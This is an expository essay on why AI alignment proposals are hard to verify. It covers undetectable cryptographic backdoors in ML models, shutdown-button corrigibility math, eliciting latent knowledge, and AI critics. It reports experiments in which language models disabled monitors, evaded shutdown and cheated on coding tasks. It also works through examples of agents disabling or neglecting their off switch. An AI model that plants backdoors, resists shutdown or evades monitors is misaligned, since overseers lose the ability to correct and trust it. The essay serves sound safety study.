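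### What NP problems can show

People often defend the idea that checking is easier by citing the theory of computation. One example is the problem of finding out whether some of the numbers in a list of 60 large numbers add up to exactly a given total. There are 2⁶⁰ possible selections, about 10¹⁸, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need 36 years to try them all. Cleverer methods are faster, but they also become slow as the list grows. Confirming that a given selection works, however, takes at most 59 additions.

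NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of those problems that a computer can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are hard to solve even though the evidence for a yes answer is easy to check.

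On 28 November, The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described P vs NP as unsolved. The same day, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported on rumours of AI discoveries too dangerous to publish.

Whether or not P equals NP, we can conclude little from the theory about checking in general. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth points out that NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it isn't evidence that solutions to other problems are easy to check.

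NP guarantees short proofs only for yes answers. If no selection from the list adds up to the total, there may be no short proof of that. The claim that a proposal has a flaw resembles a yes answer, because a single example can prove it. The claim that it has no flaw is harder to prove, because it covers everything the system might ever do. Similarly, three points were enough to refute the Jacobian conjecture, but no list of points could have proved it if it had been true.

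### Programs that halt

Wentworth's counterexample is about programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop. Anyone can write one, such as a program that only prints "hello". But no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Suppose such a program existed, and call it Judge. You could then write a second program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses Judge to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. Contrary runs forever if Judge outputs yes and halts if Judge outputs no. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore runs forever if Judge's output is that it halts, and halts if Judge's output is that it runs forever. Judge is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

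Even a tiny program can be very hard to judge. For example, a few lines of code could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. This program halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742, is false.

Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a reviewer only has to judge one program and can reject any that are hard to follow. One reply to Wentworth compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If someone delivers a pile 6.0000001 inches tall, you can ask them to make it taller instead of finding a better ruler. Likewise, a reviewer could insist on a program with no loops, or one that always stops after a million steps. Many websites similarly accept only simple formatting from users, because it's hard to verify that arbitrary web code is harmless.

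This reply works well against a careless or obscure author. But a deceptive author would submit a program that seems certain to halt but doesn't, so the reviewer would never think to send it back. Turing's theorem has no bearing on how easy such programs are to write. Commenters on Wentworth's post discussed the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide misbehaviour in innocent-looking code. One found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out, and asked for cases where they could not. Another objected that people would mostly miss such cases even if they were common.

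This evidence applies only partly to alignment proposals, because someone can prove that a security hole exists by breaking in, and there is often no equivalent test for a flaw in an alignment proposal. It mainly supports Leike's weak version, in which somebody else finds the flaw and the reviewer only has to confirm it. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, relies on the same idea. But even if every flaw were found and confirmed, the reviewer wouldn't know that none remained.

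The participants also argued about stakes. One said that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if a missed error carried the death penalty. Another replied that nobody would then be competent to write papers either. The author and the reviewer of an alignment proposal may both face stakes roughly that high.

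### A planted flaw that no feasible test can find

Checking a trained model is sometimes hopeless, given certain assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a program that approves or refuses loans. The bank can test the program's accuracy on past applications, but the company may have planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key reverse the program's decision by making a tiny change to an application.

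One of their constructions works for any model of this kind. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can easily check but which are practically impossible to produce without a secret key. An audience member at Leike's talk pointed out that this makes them the opposite of his handwritten signature (Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*).

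The company adds a routine that reads part of each application, such as the last digits of the amounts, as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the routine takes over the decision. If the signature is 256 bits long and only one value is valid, a random application has about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of triggering the routine. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find a single application on which the altered program and the original differ, even if the searcher has the program's code. ("Efficient" here means the same as "quickly" in the definition of NP.) However, someone who reads the code might notice the signature-checking routine and ask what it is for.

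Another of their constructions hides the backdoor even from someone who has the training data and every number in the model. It applies to a simple network based on "random Fourier features". The network measures the input along many randomly chosen directions, takes the cosine of each measurement and adds up the cosines with different weights. Training sets only the weights. The bank approves the loan if the sum is positive and refuses it if the sum is negative.

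The attack works because a cosine changes sign when its angle shifts by half a turn. The company draws the supposedly random directions from a doctored distribution, so that adding one secret pattern to any application shifts every angle by about half a turn. Suppose three cosines are 0.9, −0.2 and 0.5, with weights 1, 2 and 1. Their weighted sum is 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.0, so the bank approves the application. After the shift, the cosines are −0.9, 0.2 and −0.5, and the weighted sum is −1.0, so the bank refuses it.

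Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can distinguish this network from an untampered one if certain lattice problems are hard to solve. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers depends on them. The company can follow the agreed training method exactly, on the agreed data, and tamper only with the random numbers.

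A superintelligent reviewer would do no better while the assumption holds, because the proof covers every efficient algorithm, including any AI. But the assumption may be less safe than it was in 2022. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page of news headlines, reported in early December 2026 that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in post-quantum cryptography. If those flaws extend to the lattice problems used here, a test for the backdoor might exist. A fast method for solving all NP problems would defeat both constructions, since it would also reverse one-way functions.

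The proof that covers full access to the model is also narrow, since it applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose random directions stay fixed. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that networks usually get. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that the key to the lattice-based backdoor gives its owner no special power, because someone without it can efficiently find even more effective changes to the input.

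Bogdanov and colleagues show how someone training a deep network can plant a secret pattern in it. Adding this pattern to any input barely changes the output, so the network treats two very different inputs as nearly the same. The construction requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that the later layers not distort distances too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers. Even unlimited computing power would hardly help anyone tell whether the trainer had planted a pattern, because honestly trained networks of this kind contain such patterns too. The trainer knows one because they chose it together with the matrix. Anyone else would have to search for one, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

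How the attacker gets the flaw into the model also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training can teach the model a secret trigger rule from those labels, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models are consistent with this. However, the defender still needs representative examples of the trigger, and getting them may be the harder part in practice.

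### Why planted flaws say little about accidental ones

These proofs establish what a malicious trainer could do, but not how often honest training goes wrong. The lattice-based backdoor exists because somebody chose the random numbers with a key in mind, and honestly generated random numbers would almost never line up that way. And with an accidental flaw, nobody already holds the key. The 2022 result therefore does not show that ordinary models are probably full of undetectable flaws.

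The patterns that Bogdanov and colleagues describe are closer to accidental flaws, because honest networks contain them too. But the cryptography that hides these patterns from a reviewer also hides them from the deployed system, unless the system can break it or someone gives the system the key. The accidental flaws to worry about are those that a superintelligence could find and a human could not, and cryptography doesn't show how many of those exist.

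Planted flaws are a concern when the reviewer can't trust whoever built the system. Leike gives the example of a malicious AI that writes training code and secretly controls the source of the code's random numbers. A human who didn't know about the 2022 result would miss the flaw.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor they cannot detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

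They illustrate it with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Suppose n = 100, so that only the last two digits count, and you want 37 + 45 but worry that the program gets that sum wrong. You pick a random number, say 81, and use the program to compute 37 + 81, which is 18, and 45 − 81, which is 64. Then you use it to add 18 and 64, and get 82, the right answer. The random number cancels out, so you get the answer without ever giving the program 37 + 45.

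Each attempt uses three calls, so all three are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Assuming the errors are independent, you can repeat this with 101 different random numbers, take the majority answer, and be right about 99% of the time without finding out where the program goes wrong.

The 2024 paper proves that similar methods work on machine-learning tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The user then gets essentially the same answers whether or not the model had a backdoor, without looking inside the model. This guarantee depends on an assumption about the task, and the paper shows that no method can provide it without one. Judgements about which drug plans would help patients probably don't have such a simple structure, so these methods are far from being able to fix a flawed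 superintelligence.

Simpler defences are easier to evade. The 2022 paper considers averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. This neutralises a backdoor only if the alterations are larger than the attacker's, so an attacker who knows their size can design a backdoor that uses larger ones. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also show how to build a network whose backdoor survives further training, because the usual training method leaves the network unchanged.

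### Proposals built for checking

The bank can guard against doctored random numbers more directly by supplying the numbers itself and requiring proof that the company used them. It then no longer has to assume that the company chose them honestly. Similarly, before trying to test any other assumption that a proposal depends on, a reviewer can ask whether a different design could do without it. Removing some assumptions this way leaves more time to examine the rest.

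Short arguments help for a similar reason. An argument with ten steps has 45 pairs of steps that might interact badly, compared with 1,225 for an argument with 50. Levent Alpöge's Jacobian counterexample fits on three lines. His proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, also produced with Anthropic's models, takes 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Reading it at one line per second without sleeping would take 201 days, so people have to rely on the proof checker.

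Checking is also harder when people can't see which part failed. Wentworth describes an expensive product that works only if 100 workers all do their parts correctly, and the company can't test the whole product before launch. The product fails at launch, and the worker who built one of the connectors can't tell, even afterwards, whether that connector was at fault. If people could test each part separately, the reviewer would have much more evidence, though these tests would miss failures that arise only when the parts work together.

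Insisting on checkable work can mean rejecting work that is correct. Leike considers an AI that writes code relying on its "intuition" that some number is prime but can't give evidence for it. He would throw the code away even though the intuition might be right, and accept a slower program instead. He also discusses an AI that can predict a drug's effects but can't explain them, in a case where human trials would miss very slow side effects.

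The medicine company could limit its superintelligence to compounds that patients have taken for decades, and the doctors could look up whether any of them damages the liver. But the company would have to give up most of the new drugs it wanted a superintelligence for.

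## Stating the proposal exactly and attacking it by hand

When reviewers can't get a simpler proposal, they have to judge the one they have. They can start by writing down exactly what it promises and what it assumes, and then look for a situation in which the promise fails. Neither step needs a running system. Researchers have found flaws this way in proposals that looked sound, including the very simple one of giving the AI an off switch.

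### The shutdown button

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied the crudest kind of correction, a button that shuts the system down. They wanted a system that shuts down when somebody presses the button, doesn't try to prevent a press, and doesn't try to cause one. Any new systems it builds must obey the button too. Until somebody presses the button, it should pursue its normal goal. A reviewer can check a design against each of these five requirements.

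The paper assumes an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers already have one scoring rule for normal work and another that rewards shutting down, and they need to combine the two. Soares and colleagues wanted a model small enough to reason about exactly, and did not expect anyone to install a literal button.

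Suppose working is worth 10 to the agent and being shut down is worth 1. The programmers will press the button with probability 0.5, and disabling it costs the agent 0.5. The agent's options are then worth:

Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

Disable the button: 10 − 0.5 = 9.5

So the agent disables the button, and would do so for any penalty below 4.5. It does this because it gets more work done if it keeps running, and it doesn't need a survival instinct or a grudge against the programmers.

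The obvious fix, making shutdown more attractive, can give the agent a reason to get the button pressed. If shutdown is worth 20, then leaving the button alone is worth 15, while getting somebody to press it is worth 19.5, after subtracting 0.5 for causing the press. An agent that couldn't reach the button itself might then do something harmful so that the programmers would press it.

Making shutdown worth exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only while work is also worth 10. If the agent finds a way to make its work worth 30, leaving the button alone is worth 20 and disabling it is worth 29.5.

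### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a correction that keeps up with such changes, called utility indifference. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives a bonus that makes up the difference between what it expected from working and what it expects from being shut down. Here the bonus is 9:

Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (1 + 9) = 10

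Disable the button: 10 − 0.5 = 9.5

The agent now leaves the button alone. It also shuts down after a press, because the bonus doesn't depend on what it does next. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent would not accept any loss in its normal work to change the chance of a press. A reviewer could easily approve the design at this point.

But the same theorem leads to a flaw. The bonus makes a press and no press equally good, so each action is worth exactly what it would be worth if nobody pressed the button. The agent therefore has no reason to look after the button. Suppose the button needs upkeep that costs the agent 0.1:

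Maintain the button: 10 − 0.1 = 9.9

Let it decay: 10

The agent lets the shutdown button fall into disrepair. A harsher scoring rule for shutdown would not help. If it gave −1,000 whenever somebody pressed a broken button and the agent kept running, the bonus would rise to 1,010 and cancel the penalty. In the paper's example, an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when somebody presses the button.

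*Corrigibility* also gives a stranger counterexample. An agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. But it could build an arm that presses the agent's shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10 when there is no press, and the bonus gives it the same 10 after a press. The agent therefore builds the arm to get 10 instead of 5, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

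An arm and a coin are harmless enough, but an agent that cannot reach its button could get the same benefit by committing to do something destructive whenever it gets what it counts as bad news, so that people shut it down. It could also gain by changing the minds of programmers who would shut it down after good news.

The proof is correct. The flaw is that the theorem shows only that the agent won't give anything up to influence the button, while the programmers wanted an agent that keeps the button working and otherwise leaves it alone. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a page from a wiki on AI alignment, states the aim more carefully, as an AI that wants to preserve the switch and is indifferent to its use.

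Small changes in the correction also matter. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that calculates the bonus only once the agent reaches a state where somebody can press the button. An agent with this bonus may still take a detour to avoid such states. Armstrong's original version does better on upkeep than the 2015 paper's, but it makes agents act as if they had false beliefs, so they accept bad bets.

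Soares and colleagues concluded that a solution "does not yet exist". They added that even "shutdown" is hard to define for a capable agent. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building down safely could require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

### Eleven years of repairs

Later researchers have asked whether the trouble came from one clumsy correction or from the problem itself. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about a wider class of agents. First, agents that prefer one outcome to the other will try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, depending on which outcome they prefer. Second, agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Third, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence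 the button later.

One premise of the theorems is that an agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Any safe design has to violate at least one of the theorems' premises, so a reviewer can ask the designers which premise their agent violates and how they will train it to do so. When Thornley first looked at the premises, he found none that would clearly help if violated and that developers could clearly train a useful agent to violate.

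Thornley has since proposed an agent that has preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent wouldn't give anything up to live longer, because it has no preference between a long future and a short one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents of roughly this kind to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button made the game last longer. The agents chose at random between a short game and a long one, and played both well.

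Thorstad objects that this wastes a lot of performance. If the short game offers one coin and the long one a hundred, an agent that picks each half the time averages 50.5 coins instead of a hundred. A longer run is often better for the users too.

Another approach is to rank the goals. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show that if an agent adds the value of obeying a shutdown instruction to the value of its task, a valuable enough task outweighs obedience. They therefore give the instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of task value can make up for evading it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that this works only if the agent's surroundings can cope with the stop, which was also the problem with the half-finished building.

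Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward can meet all five requirements in every environment with an off switch, a way to tamper with the reward, and catastrophes that the reward mistakenly counts as good. Nayebi's solution uses five separate scores. Deferring to people has the largest weight, followed by keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss on a safety score. An agent with these scores would give up the 0.1 for upkeep, because a working switch matters more to it than a slightly better result.

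In practice, developers would have to train a model to produce these scores. Nayebi proves that small errors in the scores cause only a small chance of failure, and concludes that the remaining problem is the ordinary machine-learning one of getting good data and generalising from it. This helps because a reviewer no longer has to worry about hidden incentives in an agent that actually maximises the five scores. But the proposal still depends on an assumption much like one in the medicine proposal, that the learned measure of "the switch still works" will be right in situations unlike any in its training. A superintelligence might create many such situations.

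Soares and colleagues also warned in 2015 against telling an agent to put preserving its shutdown behaviour above every other goal. Such an agent could use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. This counterexample is worth trying on any design that ranks safety above everything else.

Two other proposals make human control the agent's main goal. In one of them, *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose AI models whose overriding aim is to help chosen people guide, correct and control them. This would solve the upkeep problem, but the designers would have to define what it means for people to control something much cleverer than themselves.

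Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, go further and propose an AI that wants to be shut down, so that if it escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming people. *The Law of Stop* reports that Vincent Conitzer made a similar suggestion in 2026. The old objection is that such an agent might threaten or manipulate people until they switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious, because an agent with access to its own off-button will simply push it.

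### A repair that almost works

The most complete repair so far comes from Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*. It makes two changes to the agent's goal. First, the agent can refuse any shutdown request for free, so paying 0.5 to disable the button would be a waste. Second, the agent gets a score for each action as if it had refused, plus a small bonus if it accepts. With the numbers from before and a bonus of 0.01, the main options are worth:

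Work and accept shutdown: 10 + 0.01 = 10.01

Work and refuse shutdown: 10

Disable the button and accept shutdown: 9.5 + 0.01 = 9.51

The agent works normally and shuts down if somebody asks. It gets the score when it chooses an action, before the action takes effect, so it can't raise the score by tampering with its own goal. Hudson proves that this design meets every requirement except the one about new systems, and that the agent loses no performance while nobody asks for a change. An extension penalises the agent for creating systems that lack the same property. The extension assumes that the designers can list all the actions that create such systems, and Hudson suggests approximating that list for now.

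A reviewer can attack this design with the old counterexample. Maintaining the button takes 0.1 off the agent's score, leaving 9.9 + 0.01 = 9.91, while letting it decay scores 10.01, so this agent neglects its button as well. The theorem still holds, because it covers what an agent does to avoid shutdown, and this agent is only saving effort. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may still prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect. People could maintain the button themselves, but they would have to know that the agent won't.

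Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the goal in a prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it noticed them planning to cheat. When they knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1% of the time with the transformed goal. With the transformed goal they still cheated in about 90% of cases, so accepting correction did not make them honest at the task itself.

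### Does the toy agent resemble a real one?

Thorstad thinks that these theorems are weaker evidence of danger than people suppose. Thornley's agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. But if people first ask the agent to shut down, their request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares at all about what people want would count defying them as bad in itself. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. He adds that the dog often disobeys but "will not eat me", so imperfect obedience does not have to be catastrophic.

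Experiments give some support to both sides. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown 88–95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by telling them more clearly how to comply.

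I think Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show how likely an agent is to resist. But people would need the button most if the agent's goals had turned out badly wrong, and that is when an argument that relies on the agent caring about their wishes is least reliable. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that is unsure what satisfies people and wants to find out. It would learn whether opiates or stimulants make people feel better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

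### Why patches fail

When a reviewer finds a counterexample, the designers usually add a rule against it. Suppose the medicine company discovers that its top-rated compound, which scores 100, destroys the liver after fifteen years, and bans it. The next-best compound is the same molecule with one atom changed, which scores 99.9 and does the same damage. If the best safe drug scores 80 and a thousand harmful variants score higher, the company needs a thousand more bans, and somebody has to recognise the harm before each one.

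Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives this pattern its name. If you penalise the best plan a search has found, the new best plan is often the most similar one that escapes the penalty. In Arbital's example, an AI with the goal of making people happy starts by telling jokes and taking out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin, and the programmers penalise that. It switches to cocaine, and then to inventing a drug that the penalties don't cover. After further penalties, it considers paying humans to administer the drug, and then an advertising campaign. Each penalty appears to work until the AI becomes clever enough to think of the next option.

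This happens only when a search covers more options than people can list and the goal leaves out part of what people care about. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, you can ban the centre square and check all the others to confirm that none serves the same purpose. The pattern also occurs among people, when companies respond to a new law with something that barely complies.

In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat used his program Eurisko to design fleets for a naval wargame. The program exploited a rule that let damaged warships swap places with supply ships, and the organisers changed the rule. Lenat wrote that their changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one of the new designs, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't slow down the rest of the fleet.

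People call a problem patch-resistant if they expect simple fixes to move it somewhere else instead of removing it. This judgement reflects what people currently know how to do and doesn't rule out a later solution. The problem of designing a shutdown button has been patch-resistant for much of its history. Soares and colleagues considered separate penalties for deceiving the programmers, blocking the button and building successors without one. They rejected the idea because the agent would still have a reason to look for loopholes in how the penalized actions were defined. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

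Arbital recommends letting the AI choose only from kinds of plans that people have approved, rather than from everything they have not banned. A rule of this kind would limit the medicine company to long-used compounds.

Christiano replied in the discussion of the Arbital page that nobody sensible would build a system that maximises something with a list of exceptions, because it "looks totally doomed". He expected reasonable people to explore designs that work, or that fail for subtle reasons. His reply is reassuring about crude patches, but a reviewer still has to worry about designs that fail for subtle reasons.

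A more hopeful reply is that a system might learn the general lesson from its patches. If a cleaning robot is told not to break a white vase, then a blue one, then a red one, it could work out that people don't want broken vases. Systems that learn from examples often generalise this way. Thorstad makes a similar point against a theorem that assumes an agent learns nothing about new situations from its training. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if its training included no albino snakes.

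The same examples can support more than one lesson. People can only patch behaviour they notice, so the patches fit both "don't do harmful things" and "don't do harmful things that people notice". More patches of the same kind would also fit both.

### A diamond in a vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) make this ambiguity the central problem of *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another part searches for sequences whose predicted video looks good to people. Most sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge only the video.

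Some sequences will look good because the diamond is safe, and others because someone has replaced it with a fake or tampered with the camera. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a part of the AI that uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The difficulty is training the reporter to answer truthfully.

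They attack it with a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible world in which the training might fail, and the builder states what the reporter should do in that world. Then the breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. The builder can object that the breaker's world makes no sense. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new proposal.

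The breaker's counterexample counts only if the AI understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and "knows" that the answer is wrong. The world it describes can be unlikely, because Christiano and colleagues demand a method that works in the worst case. They fear that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another. They also think attacking simple invented cases is quicker than waiting for experiments.

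The first proposal is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people can tell exactly what happened, and hope that it stays honest on hard ones. The breaker describes two reporters. One translates the predictor's information about what happened into human terms. The other answers with whatever a person who watched the video would believe. Their answers are identical on the easy cases, so training may produce either. If the labelers make a mistake, the second reporter scores better in training because it copies the mistake.

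The builder then suggests having one person operate the vault and try to fool another. The operator knows what really happened and can supply the right answers. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera. The operator uses number 9, while the observer happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer now gives wrong answers in training.

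In response, the breaker imagines a reporter that checks all hundred weaknesses but reasons using only human knowledge. It gets right every training example that the honest reporter gets right. Later, the AI thinks of an attack exploiting a fact about transistors that no human has discovered, and this reporter reports that the diamond is safe.

The builder could have AI assistants teach people more science, perhaps with the help of debate. Christiano and colleagues generously assume that the assistants are honest and do this well. Even so, training a neural network may produce some knowledge more efficiently than doing science that people can follow. The vault's AI could then know things that its human operators could not learn with any reasonable amount of resources. And if people adopted the AI's way of modelling the world, they might find nothing in it that corresponds to "diamond" or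 "robber", and so no longer know how to answer the question.

### The prize contest

The Alignment Research Center then invited other people to play the builder. According to its *ELK prize results*, the contest ran in January and February 2022 and drew 197 proposals. The center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal earned a prize if the judges thought it overcame every counterexample they had listed so far.

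The same few counterexamples defeated many of the proposals. Some entrants noticed that a reporter that copies human beliefs gives the same answer whenever the video is the same, and suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. But a dishonest reporter can vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among stories that fit the video. Others wanted to detect whether a reporter contained a model of human beliefs, but a reporter could contain a scrambled version of that model and might still be simpler than an honest reporter.

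The most common prize-winning idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would help little, but the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. If the designers prevented that, it could hide the code in its answers to questions that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The designers could leave out such questions, but any case where tampering is plausible also contains many details that the video doesn't settle.

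Another prize-winning idea was that small changes in the world should cause only small changes in the reporter's answers. If a thief puts a screen in front of the camera a little faster each time, an honest reporter keeps saying that the diamond is gone. A reporter that copies human beliefs suddenly changes its answer once the screen goes up too quickly for the camera to record. The idea fails if the predictor stores its knowledge in something like sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the text but makes it describe a very different world.

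The 32 prize-winning proposals survived all the published attacks, but the judges then thought of new attacks, and the results page gives a counterexample to every family of these proposals. If the judges had been less inventive, the proposals might have looked like solutions. However, some of the later counterexamples need extra pessimistic assumptions, and the Alignment Research Center isn't sure that one of them is computationally feasible. A proposal that fails under those assumptions could still work in the real world.

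The contest also suggests that 197 people working on a problem make fewer than 197 independent attempts. The organisers had already considered most of the approaches that entrants submitted, and were surprised by how similar the proposals were. About 90% of the entries fell into roughly sixteen families.

Christiano and colleagues had hoped to be well on the way to a solution by the end of 2022, or to a clear sense of why the problem is hard. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, returns to the vault example and looks for a way to tell whether the AI predicts that the diamond is safe or only that it will appear safe.

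### Failures that nobody imagines

A breaker can suppose that an attack exists without working out its details, which someone looking for bugs in a program can't do. To find the OpenBSD bug, somebody had to work out the exact sequence of numbers that crashed the machine. Christiano and colleagues could use the attack on the transistors without knowing any of the physics. People can therefore allow for a searcher that knows far more than they do, which makes the capability gap less of an obstacle.

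But someone still has to think of the supposition. The researchers playing the game aim for a method for which they "can't think of any counterexamples, despite trying hard", and Schneier's remark about ciphers applies directly. The coin and the arm show how odd a failure can be even when the agent is only a few lines of algebra, and a real system would have far more places where a failure could go unnoticed.

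A breaker examining the medicine proposal could suppose that some drug causes a kind of harm no doctor has ever seen, and the company couldn't rule that out. But neither the breaker nor the company would have considered how the plans affect the people who read them unless one of them had first noticed that a plan is also a piece of writing.

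## Using AI critics and debate to look for flaws

A breaker can only try attacks that somebody has thought of, and AI models can suggest more. An AI critic is a model that reads a piece of work and lists its flaws. OpenAI researchers, including Leike, trained critics for summaries in 2022 and for code in 2024. The 2022 critics helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed, but models have improved so much since then that these studies are mainly of historical interest. Researchers have now tested critics on research papers, proofs and scientific code, which are more like an alignment proposal.

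### What critics catch and miss

Researchers usually test critics by planting errors in good papers, so they know what there is to find. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, planted 713 errors in machine-learning papers, each of which invalidated an important claim. Each model could name ten suspicious passages, and GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, included the right one 39.1% of the time. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, and their best system caught 71.6%. That system takes GPT-5.5 through a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary, so the model can detect when a symbol has changed meaning since several sections earlier. Without this help, GPT-5.5 caught 59.8%. The two studies used different errors and different scoring, so the gap between their results doesn't reliably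 show how much critics have improved.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 of them, and all the systems together caught 93. In each of the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted something instead of changing it. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that its authors had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system pointed out that it was missing.

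This weakness matters because the worst flaw in a proposal may be an assumption that nobody wrote down. The medicine proposal, for example, never mentions that a plan can persuade the people who read it. Human reviewers seem to be better at noticing problems with a work as a whole. When Nguyen and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of 70 papers, humans wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the whole paper, such as comments on its novelty. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a similar result for 72 student projects, where AI reviewers reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.

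Using several critics helps because different models catch different errors. In the eight-field study, six models together caught 83.3% of the errors, about 12 percentage points more than the best model alone. But models also miss some of the same errors, which limits the gain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a finding that nine leading AI judges together provide about as much information as two independent ones.

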